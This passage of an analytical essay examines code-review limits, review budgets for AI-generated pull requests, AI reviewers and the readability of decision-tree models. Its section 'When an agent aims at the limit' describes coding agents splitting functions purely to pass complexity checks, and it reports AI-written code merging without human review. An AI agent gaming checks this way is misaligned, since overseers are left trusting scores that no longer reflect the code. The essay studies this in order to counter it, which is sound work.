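4. When a change doesn't fit, the reviewer loses track of part of it and misses defects there.
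5. One limit on the number of lines therefore suits all reviewers.

Psychologists broadly agree that working memory is small. George Miller's 1956 estimate was about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later put the number nearer four. But the claim that a reviewer must hold the whole change in memory is doubtful. To catch the swapped inputs, she needs to remember the order of three names, however many other lines the change contains. She may need only the line in front of her to catch a local defect, which fits Baum's experiment, where memory scores were unrelated to finding local defects.

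Lines are also the wrong unit, because people remember chunks, which have no fixed length. Hatton's argument about component size has the same problem. To fit 200 to 400 lines into four to seven chunks, each chunk would have to contain about 30 to 100 lines. Renaming a function in 600 places can be a single chunk, while a dozen lines of unfamiliar code may contain more chunks than a reader can remember at once. Chunking might also explain why change A was no harder than change B despite its length, since a reader who recognises a moved block can treat it as one chunk.

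The size of a chunk also depends on the reader. Baum and colleagues cite research by Bergersen and Gustafsson, who found that working memory affected programmers' performance through their knowledge of programming. Someone who knows the parcel shop's code may recognize the whole pricing function as one familiar rule, while a newcomer has to keep track of each condition. A limit that suited the newcomer's memory would be far too low for the person who knows the code.

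Finally, code stays on the screen, whereas each letter in the memory test disappeared after a moment and people could not look at it again. A reviewer who forgets the order of a function's inputs can scroll back or search for the name, as some of Baum's participants often did. Looking back takes time, so a small working memory may make a careful reviewer slower without making her miss more. But looking back helps only if she realises she needs to. Nothing about the call in `checkout.py` looks suspicious, so she may read past it even when going slowly, unless she remembers the definition or habitually checks every call.

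The evidence on memory supports advice about connections between pieces of code better than it supports a line limit. A programmer can keep a definition and its calls in the same change, mention in the description which files depend on each other, and leave unrelated edits for another change. A review tool could show the definition beside the call, or warn when the names of the arguments don't match the order of the parameters. A team may still want a line limit, because reviewers seem to find a smaller share of the defects in large changes. It would have to base the number on its own review records, as Fagan advised for reading speeds, rather than on the capacity of working memory.

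## Review budgets for programs written by AI

A team that limits the size of each change can still receive more code than it can read. This happens easily with coding agents, which are AI programs that take a written task, edit the files and submit the result as a pull request. A team that uses them needs to know how much code it can read in a day, as well as how much one person should read in a single change.

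### How much more code there is to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026 about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written, and the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

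Counting pull requests understates the extra reading, because the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. In the researchers' statistical model, the number of pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times its earlier level, and the number of changed lines per developer rose to 2.2 times. If the whole company followed the same pattern, the number of lines each reviewer had to review rose about 2.5 times.

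The company kept up partly by reviewing more and partly by reviewing less closely. The table gives approximate figures for 100 pull requests from before the rise and for the 310 that arrived in the same length of time at the end of the study, calculated from the shares that He and colleagues report.

| Human review | Before, out of 100 | At the end, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
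| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Over the same period, the share that received an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, but this is a weak test because it misses faults that nobody noticed or that were fixed without undoing the whole change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers had no records to show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that the AI tools had introduced. They also describe the company as unusually favourable to AI tools, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would.

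Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and collected 2,590 survey responses there. Of those who could compare the present with the time before AI tools, 56 per cent said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22 per cent said easier. Forty-seven per cent said their reviews now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19 per cent said the opposite. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9 per cent of those invited answered the survey, and people who find reviewing a burden may have been more likely to answer.

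Changes written by AI seem to have more lines, but not to touch more files. In Newman's survey, 60 per cent said they met oversized changes more often than before, and 13 per cent less often. At the company that He's team studied, changes labelled as AI-written had a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. But as pull requests there grew longer, the number of files in each stayed the same. This matters because the number of directories a change touched was the best predictor of missed security defects in Chromium OS. A 66-line change to two files may be easier to check than a 41-line change to five.

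Findings also differ on how quickly these changes get through review. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, but reviewers accepted fewer of them. In He and colleagues' own data, AI-written pull requests merged as often as others and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the merge, even after the researchers allowed for size, author and month.

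### How much of it people visibly read

Most pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects show no sign of a human reader. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61.4 per cent, review only by AI programs for 22.7 per cent, and some human participation for the remaining 15.9 per cent. That participation could be minimal, since the count includes comments such as "thanks" and instructions telling an agent what to fix.

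The record also omits people who read code without writing anything. Duma's team counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, even if somebody had approved it. Under that rule, the share of pull requests with human review at the company in He's study would fall from 68 to 21 per cent. But an approval without comments doesn't prove that anyone read the code, so the share of code that people read could be between the two figures or below both.

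In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same for agents' work (30.1 per cent) as for people's (30.8 per cent). These figures don't suggest that people neglect agents' work because they trust it too much or can't be bothered with it. The form of participation did differ, since about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI program, compared with under 2 per cent on people's.

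Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that review had thinned for code both with and without detected AI use. They compared open-source AI projects from 224 organisations before coding agents were common, in early 2024, and afterwards, up to June 2026. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use still received a formal human review. The share for those with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers weighted contributors equally. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 36 per cent of the 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent for the rest.

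Dividing by lines exaggerates this drop, just as it distorted the Cisco results. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to 35 per cent of its old value. The observed falls are close to that, so reviewers may have put in about as much effort as before and spread it over far more code, as they would with a fixed budget. Another possibility is that AI wrote many of the changes without detected AI use, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

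Accounts that submit pull requests in bulk are an exception. Bodkin's team found 42 accounts with at least 300 merged pull requests in one quarter. By the end of the study, fewer than 30 per cent of their changes received human review, down from about half in early 2024.

These figures weaken Chin and Holmes's argument that somebody must have understood any code that passed review. When nearly a third of a company's pull requests merge without a human reviewer and AI tools wrote most of them, the company may have code that nobody has understood, including the person who submitted it.

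### Whether AI-written code is harder to understand

Reviewers would need a bigger budget for AI-written code if it were harder to follow than other code of the same length. The main controlled test of this is *Echoes of AI*, an experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers extended programs that other people had written with AI help. They report no penalty for the developers who extended this code. That is reassuring about code written by a person with an AI tool, but an agent working alone may write a different kind of program.

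Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and did worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they did not save a significant amount of time.

The two results are compatible because Borg tested the next person to work on the code, while Shen and Tamkin tested the person who produced it. Code can be readable even if its nominal author has never read it. In Newman's survey, 49 per cent said they now more often met authors who could not explain their own changes, and 26 per cent said less often.

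Review takes more work when the author doesn't know the code, even if the code is clear. When a programmer writes 200 lines by hand, she reads each one at least once before a colleague does, and can catch some of the defects. If an agent writes the 200 lines and the programmer submits them unread, the colleague is the first person to read them. The developers in Newman's survey seem to agree. Asked which two of 14 practices helped most, they most often chose expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them.

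Companies that sell tools for measuring programmers' work have also published figures on defects, but the figures conflict and are hard to interpret. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from one of these companies, Faros AI, on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than output, though incidents per pull request would also rise if pull requests simply became larger. Jellyfish, a rival company, reports that in a preliminary analysis of its data on 100,000 engineers by two Harvard economists, code quality doesn't seem to be suffering. These reports give a team reason to check its own records, but they aren't a sound basis for setting a limit.

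### A limit per change and a limit per day

Suppose a team has four reviewers, and each can do two one-hour sessions a day at 300 lines an hour. The team can read 4 × 2 × 300 = 2,400 lines a day. If its agents submit 10,000 lines a day, 7,600 go unread.

A 200-line limit on changes splits the 10,000 lines into 50 changes. The reviewers have time for 12 of them, so 38 changes, or 7,600 lines, still go unread. If the agents submit *V* lines a day in changes of *s* lines, and the team can read *C* lines a day, it reads *C*/*s* of the *V*/*s* changes. The unread code is (*V*/*s* − *C*/*s*) × *s* = *V* − *C* lines a day, which doesn't depend on the size of each change.

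A size limit on each change can still help reviewers find more of the defects in the code they read. Suppose defects are evenly spread, and reviewers find 50 per cent of those in the large changes they read and 60 per cent of those in the small ones. Reading 24 per cent of the code would then catch 12 per cent of all defects if changes were large and 14.4 per cent if they were small. With large changes, doubling the review hours would let the team read 48 per cent of the code and catch 24 per cent of all defects. When a team has this much more code than it can review, the share that people read matters more than the size of each change.

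The figure of 2,400 depends on assumptions about speed and hours that a team should replace with its own records. This team's ten hours a week is somewhat high, since the median respondent in Newman's survey spent six to ten hours a week on reviews.

| Assumption | Lines read per day | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lines an hour, SmartBear's maximum | 4,000 | 40% |
| 300 lines an hour | 2,400 | 24% |
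| 200 lines an hour, the limit Kemerer and Paulk tested | 1,600 | 16% |
| 300 lines an hour, but only six hours a week each | 1,440 | 14% |
| 300 lines an hour, with two people reading every change | 1,200 | 12% |

None of these comes near 10,000 lines. To read everything, the team would need 17 reviewers, or its four reviewers would have to read 1,250 lines an hour. The AgileConnection article suggests that people reading at that speed may not really be looking at the code. If the team reads each change before merging it, the queue grows by 38,000 lines in a five-day week, or about 16 days of reading.

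The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same kind of bottleneck in the wider software industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, they conclude that large gains in writing code shrink by the time software reaches users, because people still do other parts of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. That is low, since zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all.

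For such a low value, a standard formula gives output as (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³) raised to the power −⅓, where AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight. Both efforts start at 1, and so does output. Doubling AI effort raises output to 1.21, but no increase in AI effort can raise it above 1.26 unless human effort grows too. The equal weights are only an illustration, and human effort here includes much more than review.

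### Submitting less code

The simplest way to stay within the budget is to let agents submit only as much as the team can read. The team in the example would accept 2,400 lines a day and leave other tasks waiting until reviewers had time. A person would read every line, and programmers would have to decide which changes were worth making.

Under a cap, this team would give up three-quarters of the code its agents can write, but the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage, so much of the extra code seems to bring little benefit to users so far. Some of the extra code is also unnecessary. In Newman's survey, 27 per cent of reviewers said that at least half the time they found code that reimplemented something the program already had. A cap would give authors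 a reason to reuse the existing function.

An agent can meet a cap on lines by packing more into each line. Such a cap also counts a line that renames a function the same as a line in a new payment system. A team could avoid both problems by capping the hours of pending review instead of the lines it accepts, but someone would then have to estimate the hours before reading the code.

### Choosing what to read

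A team that cannot review all its code can choose which parts to read. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 lines deal with payments, passwords and customers' data, and contain 70 per cent of the serious defects. Reviewers who find half the serious defects in the code they read would catch 12 per cent of them by reading 2,400 lines chosen at random. If they read the 2,000 risky lines first and then 400 others, they would catch about 36 per cent.

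That threefold gain depends on knowing where the risk is, and complexity scores are a weak guide. Reviewers have traditionally judged risk partly by who wrote the change, but AI tools have made that harder. One of Newman's interviewees said he used to read a reliable colleague's work less rigorously, but now has to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it, because he can't tell how closely the colleague looked at the code.

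A fixed rule about risk also leaves some code permanently unread. If reviewers never open the 8,000 lines classed as safe, they will not find out when the classification is wrong. Reading a random sample of the safe changes can reveal some of these mistakes, and anyone trying to slip something past the reviewers can't predict which changes they will read.

Sampling is good at revealing a widespread problem but poor at catching a particular defect. If 5 of the day's 50 changes are faulty, a random sample of 12 will include at least one of them about 76 per cent of the time. On average, though, reviewers will open only 1.2 of the faulty changes, and the other 3.8 will go through unread. If a single change contains a disastrous mistake, reviewers have only a 24 per cent chance of even opening it.

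Bodkin and colleagues propose spot-checking people's understanding of the code instead of the code itself. They designed these comprehension audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where AI now writes most of the code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain its design, behaviour and results. They may use software to navigate the code but must answer without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until somebody can.

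If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits are enough for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. At 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Unlike a size limit, an audit of this kind gives authors a reason to read what their agents write. It also takes much more time than reading 200 lines, since the auditors have to study the work before a meeting that may last 90 minutes. Nobody has yet tried the scheme. An audit would show whether people understand the code, but people who understand a program can still miss its defects.

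### Reading specifications and tests instead

Reviewers can also save time by reading the specification (a written statement of the intended behaviour) and a set of tests instead of the code. A machine checks whether the code behaves as intended, and the team merges it if it passes.

The price in the parcel function depends on whether the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, whether it is express and whether the customer is a member. That makes eight combinations, so a reviewer can check a table of eight prices. The table stays the same length whether an agent writes the function in 10 lines or 200. A row for a light express parcel would also have exposed the original defect, a price of 5 euros instead of 10.

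But the tests protect the shop only if they are independent of the code. If an agent misreads the request and then writes both the function and the tests, the tests will check for 5 euros and pass. The eight rows also don't cover a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms, or a call elsewhere that passes the express and membership values in the wrong order.

Tests also take time to read. If 2,000 lines of code come with 3,000 lines of tests, a reviewer who reads the tests instead of the code has more to read. Reviewing the expected behaviour instead of the code saves time only when that behaviour can be described in something much shorter than the program, such as a price table.

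Developers value explanations of intent even when they still read the code. In Newman's survey, giving reviewers more context about the author's intent ranked second among the 14 practices. This ranking reflects developers' opinions of what is helpful. Measuring how well reviewers find defects would require an experiment that plants defects in agents' changes and compares reviewers who read the code with reviewers who spend the same time on the specification and tests.

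### AI reviewers

AI programs can also review code, and they have no two-hour limit. Suppose the day's 10,000 lines contain 100 defects, and an AI reviewer finds 60 of them. If people then read 24 per cent of the code and find half of the remaining defects in it, about 35 defects survive. Without the AI reviewer, 88 would survive. On these figures, an AI reviewer of modest ability finds far more defects than four careful people because it reads all the code.

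The calculation assumes that the 40 defects the AI reviewer misses are no harder for people to find than the others. They are probably harder, and they may also resemble one another. If the AI reviewer and the agent that wrote the code come from the same model, both may misread the request in the same way. More than half of the people who answered Newman's question about missed issues said that, at least half the time, AI comments failed to catch all the important ones.

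Checking an AI reviewer's comments can also use up the human time the tool is meant to save. If it writes 20 comments per thousand lines, the team gets 200 comments a day. At two minutes each, checking them takes 6.7 hours, which leaves 1.3 of the team's eight hours for reading code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89 per cent of those who answered said they check whether AI comments are valid or relevant.

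This may help explain why people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who did not. Another possible reason, based on the interviews, is that developers turn to AI review because they are already overloaded. There is no sign in the survey that adopting these tools has solved the problem, although 68 per cent of respondents believed that AI had made their reviewing faster.

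An AI reviewer can send its comments to the author or the authoring agent before any colleague sees the change, so that colleagues don't have to sort through them. Many developers in Newman's study worked this way and rated it highly. The author must still judge which comments are right, because an agent that acts on a mistaken comment can add a defect to correct code.

### When an agent aims at the limit

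Teams often give agents the same automatic checks that they use for people's code, so an agent will rewrite a function until it passes. This changes what a passing score means. The depot function from earlier, with its three nested structures, has a Cognitive Complexity of 6. An agent facing a limit of 2 could produce this:

```python
def morning(is_open, shelves):
    if is_open:
        morning_part_2(shelves)

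def morning_part_2(shelves):
    for shelf in shelves:
        morning_part_3(shelf)

def morning_part_3(shelf):
    while shelf.has_space():
        shelf.add_parcel()
```

Each function now scores 1. The program behaves as before, and a reader who wants to know when the depot adds a parcel must still combine the same three conditions, now from three places. Splitting code this way lowers the score at any depth of nesting. Nine structures nested inside one another score 45, three times SonarSource's limit, but nine functions that each contain one structure and a call to the next score 9 in total.

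Naming the last function `fill_shelf` would let many readers skip it, but the scores would stay the same. The checker therefore cannot distinguish a split that moves detail into a function with a trustworthy name from one that scatters the detail.

Programmers could always split a function just to lower its Cognitive Complexity score, and some did. But splitting a function by hand takes effort, and a person doing it may look for a sensible boundary along the way. An agent can split one in seconds. If agents write code specifically to lower the score, the score may correlate less with reading time, because it can fall while the code stays just as hard to read.

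This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, though the law doesn't always apply. The company in He's study made the number of merged pull requests its target, which gave everyone a reason to split their work into tiny pieces. Yet the median pull request grew, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. An agent that must pass an automatic check before it can finish has a more direct incentive to game the measure than those people, who answered to colleagues.

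The metric stays more useful if the team doesn't show it to the agent. The team could calculate the scores after the agent has finished and use them to choose which functions a person reads. Like a length limit, this only requires that functions with higher scores be riskier on average. It would also help to add a function's complexity to that of any functions only it uses, because splitting it would then lower the total much less often. Neither approach measures clarity directly, so the team could occasionally time a colleague working out what one of the agent's functions returns.

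### Whether complex code defeats AI readers too

Human limits might matter less if AI programs read most of the code. An AI reviewer does not get tired after an hour. It can also run a function instead of tracing it by eye, so the loops that slowed people down in Ajami's experiment may not slow it down.

Missing context does seem to cause trouble. Newman's interviewees said that AI tools made more mistakes in old code that mixed several styles, and in very large collections of code where the relevant example was hard to find. One of them worked in a collection of more than 22,000 projects. Duma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tufano and colleagues, which found that automated reviewers handled simple changes more reliably than changes that required a broad understanding of the program. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is out of date, though its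 direction may still hold.

The results at He's company fit the same pattern. When developers started using AI, their output rose by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. But the newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, and the researchers measured how much people produced with AI, not how well the AI understood the code.

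None of this evidence isolates the effect of complexity. Old code tends to be longer, more tangled and worse documented, so the size confound affects research on AI readers as much as research on people. A fair test would give a model functions of equal length with different amounts of nesting, and ask it to predict outputs and find planted defects without running the code. It should also include mechanically split versions like the depot example. If models do worse on the split versions, a limit that pushes agents to split their functions would make the code harder for both human and AI reviewers to check.

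## Whether limits for code carry over to the logic of a predictive model

A predictive model turns facts about a case into a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will miss a payment. The logic of some models fits on a page. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, a rule list gives a result for each set of conditions, and a scoring table assigns points to be added up. A programmer can write any of these as a short function, so software teams could apply the limits they already use for code, such as 24 lines or a Cognitive Complexity of 15.

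An automatic checker will score such a function like any other code. But a good score is useful only if it means people can check the model, and whether it does depends on what they are checking for.

### A decision tree as a program

Suppose the parcel shop uses its delivery records to train a model that predicts late parcels. A learning algorithm searches the records for the questions that best separate late parcels from punctual ones, and produces this tree:

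```python
def late_risk(km, hour, kg):
    # chance of late delivery, in per cent
    if km > 310:
        if hour > 15:
            if kg > 12.4:
                return 62
            else:
                return 41
        else:
            if kg > 21.7:
                return 38
            else:
                return 19
    else:
        if hour > 17:
            if km > 85:
                return 27
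            else:
                return 12
        else:
            if kg > 18.2:
                return 9
            else:
                return 14
```

The tree has seven tests and eight outcomes, and its depth is three because every parcel goes through three tests. For a 20-kilogram parcel posted at 10 in the morning to an address 50 kilometres away, the answers are no, no and yes, and the prediction is 9 per cent.

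The function has seven tests, so its cyclomatic complexity is 8. For Cognitive Complexity, the outermost test adds one point, the two tests nested inside it add two each and the four innermost tests add three each, for a subtotal of 17. The seven `else` lines add one point each, which brings the total to 24.

The same model can also be written as eight flat rules, one for each outcome:

```python
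if km > 310 and hour > 15 and kg > 12.4:
    return 62
if km > 310 and hour > 15 and kg <= 12.4:
    return 41
# ...and so on for the other six outcomes
```

Each rule adds one point for the `if` and one for the run of `and`s, so the total is 16. Cyclomatic complexity instead rises from 8 to 25, because McCabe counted all three conditions in every rule.

Two smaller edits reduce the Cognitive Complexity further. Where an `else` contains only another `if`, the programmer can merge the two into Python's `elif`, which avoids the nesting penalty. She can also remove every `else` and unindent its contents one level, because each `return` already ends the function.

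| Way of writing the tree | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity | Tests to run one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, with every `else` | 23 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Eight flat rules | 17 | 25 | 16 | 8.5 on average |
| Nested, with `elif` where possible | 20 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Nested, without `else` | 16 | 8 | 12 | 3 |

The average of 8.5 assumes that all eight outcomes are equally common and that the reader abandons each rule at its first false condition.

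All four functions make the same prediction for every parcel, yet their Cognitive Complexity ranges from 12 to 24. The first two functions in the table exceed SonarSource's default limit, while only the flat rules exceed McCabe's limit of 10. The score also depends on the programming language. Campbell's specification makes an exception for COBOL because it has no `else if`, and the fully nested version would score 15 under that exception.

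The score therefore measures the model's layout as text. It is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to follow one case. A fourth level would double the tree to 16 outcomes and raise the fully nested version's score from 24 to 64, but a reader following one parcel would do only one more test.

### What the reviewer has to do

Three kinds of review are easily confused, and each resembles a different kind of experiment on code.

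| Task | Example question | Similar experiments on code |
|---|---|---|
| Predict one output | What is the predicted risk for this parcel? | Ajami's range programs, Morzeck's indentation tests |
| Describe the whole model | Which parcels does the model treat as risky? | The exam questions that asked students to explain code in plain English |
| Find a fault | Which predictions should the shop not rely on? | Baum's code reviews, the repairs of real defects in Java libraries |

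Even for ordinary code, a metric that suits one task may not suit another, as the students' exam marks showed.

The main studies of people reading models date from 2011 to 2019 and used models that were small even then. They are still useful because they measured human readers, who have changed much less than models since then.

### Predicting one output

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what models would predict. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, with step-by-step boxes for the arithmetic. They then judged what each model would predict if one input changed slightly. The results cover the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

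| Model | Right on the original case | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Complexity metrics would rank these models in nearly the opposite order. A programmer can write the regression and the network as sums and multiplications, with one comparison at the end to choose yes or no. Each then has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, however many weights it contains, while a tree's complexity is one more than its number of tests. A complexity limit would therefore favour the models that people found harder to follow.

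Slack and colleagues proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one case. In their example tree, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten tests takes 32. Counting operations avoids the trouble that complexity metrics had with the loops in Ajami's experiment. People took longer as the operation count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. People did consistently badly on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No other model had counts that high, so the cause could be the number of operations or the kind of model.

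Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested the effects of path length and tree size separately in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). They showed 69 people, mostly students and data-mining researchers, trees with 3 to 11 leaves, or outcomes, that sorted animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. When people had to classify an animal, a longer path to the answer slowed them significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons between trees of similar size and shape. Extra leaves also slowed them, but not when the answer was near the top of the tree.

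In the indentation experiments, readers likewise answered faster when they could skip whole blocks. If reviewers only need to check individual predictions, a limit on depth makes more sense than a limit on total size. A tree of depth six can have 64 leaves, but checking one prediction means following at most six tests.

### Extra lines and extra concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants used sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, a subject nobody could already know about. They predicted a recommendation, checked one they were given, or decided whether it would still be right after one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed practice questions and did not take implausibly long.

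Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time for a correct answer, and each extra concept (a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules) added about six. Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. A limit on lines would not account for most of that difference.

Giving a concept its own name made people slower still. They took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept on a separate line and referred to it by name than when the rules repeated its conditions in place. Extracting code into a function also slowed people down in some of da Costa's programs.

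The experiment's design limited how much names could help, though. Lage and colleagues wrote every question so that people had to work through all the concepts and could never use a name to skip a definition. A loan officer who already knows what "recent default" means might well read the named version faster.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this led people to slow down when the task was harder. Readers of code also seem to respond to difficulty this way.

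### Understanding the whole model

Piltaver's team also asked people to rate how comprehensible whole trees were. The average ratings of 11 trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. People's ratings of a whole tree therefore followed its total size, although path length mattered most when they classified a single animal.

When a programmer writes a tree as nested branches, its cyclomatic complexity equals its number of leaves, which is 8 for the late-parcel tree. Cyclomatic complexity would therefore have matched these ratings almost perfectly, far better than any metric matched readers' performance on ordinary code. A tree consists entirely of branches, so counting them leaves little out. But the trees had at most ten leaves, the ratings were opinions, and averaging over 52 people removed individual differences.

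People did worse on a task that required searching the tree. When they had to find an unusual property of a class, such as flightlessness in birds, 73 per cent of their answers were correct, compared with 98 per cent when they classified an animal. Data-mining experts got 89 per cent of the search questions right and students 64 per cent. A size limit based on how well people classify single cases would be far too high for questions that require searching the tree.

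The format of a model, as well as its size, affects how easily people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a model. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students classified cases, checked statements about a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The last task requires understanding both models in full. The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. The eight flat rules for late parcels contain the same information as such a table, and have the highest cyclomatic complexity of the four versions. The students had no experience with any of the formats, so the results may not apply to people who read trees every day.

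Turning a tree into code may even make it harder to read. On a scale from −3 to 3, Piltaver's respondents preferred a diagram of a tree to an indented plain-text version by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 points for a tree with four leaves over one with ten. They had already answered dozens of questions using that style of diagram, which probably exaggerated their preference for diagrams.

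### Seeing a model's mistakes

A reviewer who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every group, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

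In the first experiment, people who saw the formula with two facts about each apartment were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, though doing so would have improved their estimates. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not.

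The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People also corrected the model's mistakes better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

The participants were members of the public who judged one apartment at a time and were not asked to inspect the formula for faults. An expert looking for faults might use it better. Still, the experiments show that making a model easier to simulate does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Software teams also risk missing mistakes if they judge readability only by how quickly people can predict a function's output.

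### Recent measures that leave out the reader

Researchers have since looked for ways to compare models without recruiting people each time. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied policies, the rules by which a trained system chooses its next action in a game or a simulated robot. They trained simpler models to copy the decisions of large neural networks, a process known as distillation. This produced about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, weighted sums and small networks.

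The researchers translated these policies into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. They measured the time a computer took to choose one action, as a proxy for the work of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. They did not use cyclomatic or Cognitive Complexity. The translation was essential because, when the programs called library functions instead, policies of the same kind got almost the same score even if one was many times larger than another. The four versions of the late-parcel tree have a similar problem, so a team that wants to compare models by any code metric should first write them all in one fixed style.

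Trees did better than networks on running time, but when the researchers measured bytes, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This supports setting separate limits for following one decision and for reading the whole model.

Neither measure has been checked against people reading these programs. Kohler and colleagues argue that their results agree with earlier user studies, but the agreement is on broad patterns, such as trees being easier to follow than networks. A computer can multiply by 30.83 about as quickly as it can compare two numbers, but a person can't. Size in bytes is just another measure of length, and descriptive names increase it. Replacing `s[0]` with `position` makes the program larger but probably easier to understand.

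Other researchers have tried to make neural networks small enough to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained on Python code with most of their connections set to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed the parts the model did not need and counted the rest. One model needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

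An edge count resembles DepDegree, which counts the links between steps in a program. A circuit with nine edges fits on a page, but it explains only one narrow behaviour of a much larger model, just as reading one function explains only one part of a program. The nodes also have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents. As with lines of code, setting a limit on edges would require testing how well people understand circuits of different sizes.

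### What a threshold means

The 20 kilograms in the pricing function came from the shop's price list. If a programmer types 25 by mistake, a reviewer can compare the code with the list and a test can catch the error. An algorithm chose the 12.4 kilograms in `late_risk` by trying many thresholds and keeping the one that best fitted the records. With another month of data, it might have chosen 11.9. A reviewer cannot call 12.4 a mistake, because nobody intended a particular value.

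A model can therefore be faulty even when every line does exactly what the training process produced. The last two outcomes in the tree give heavy local parcels a 9 per cent risk of delay and lighter ones 14 per cent. Suppose the shop's owner delivered heavy local parcels in her own van while the shop was collecting the records, and has since sold the van. The prediction for heavy parcels fitted the old records but is now wrong. Someone could follow the code perfectly and miss this, while a driver who has never read a program might spot it at once.

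This kind of fault resembles a delocalised defect, except that one of the pieces is outside the program. Scrolling back or putting related functions on the same screen will not help find it. Neither will testing the model on parcels held out from the old records, because the owner delivered those too.

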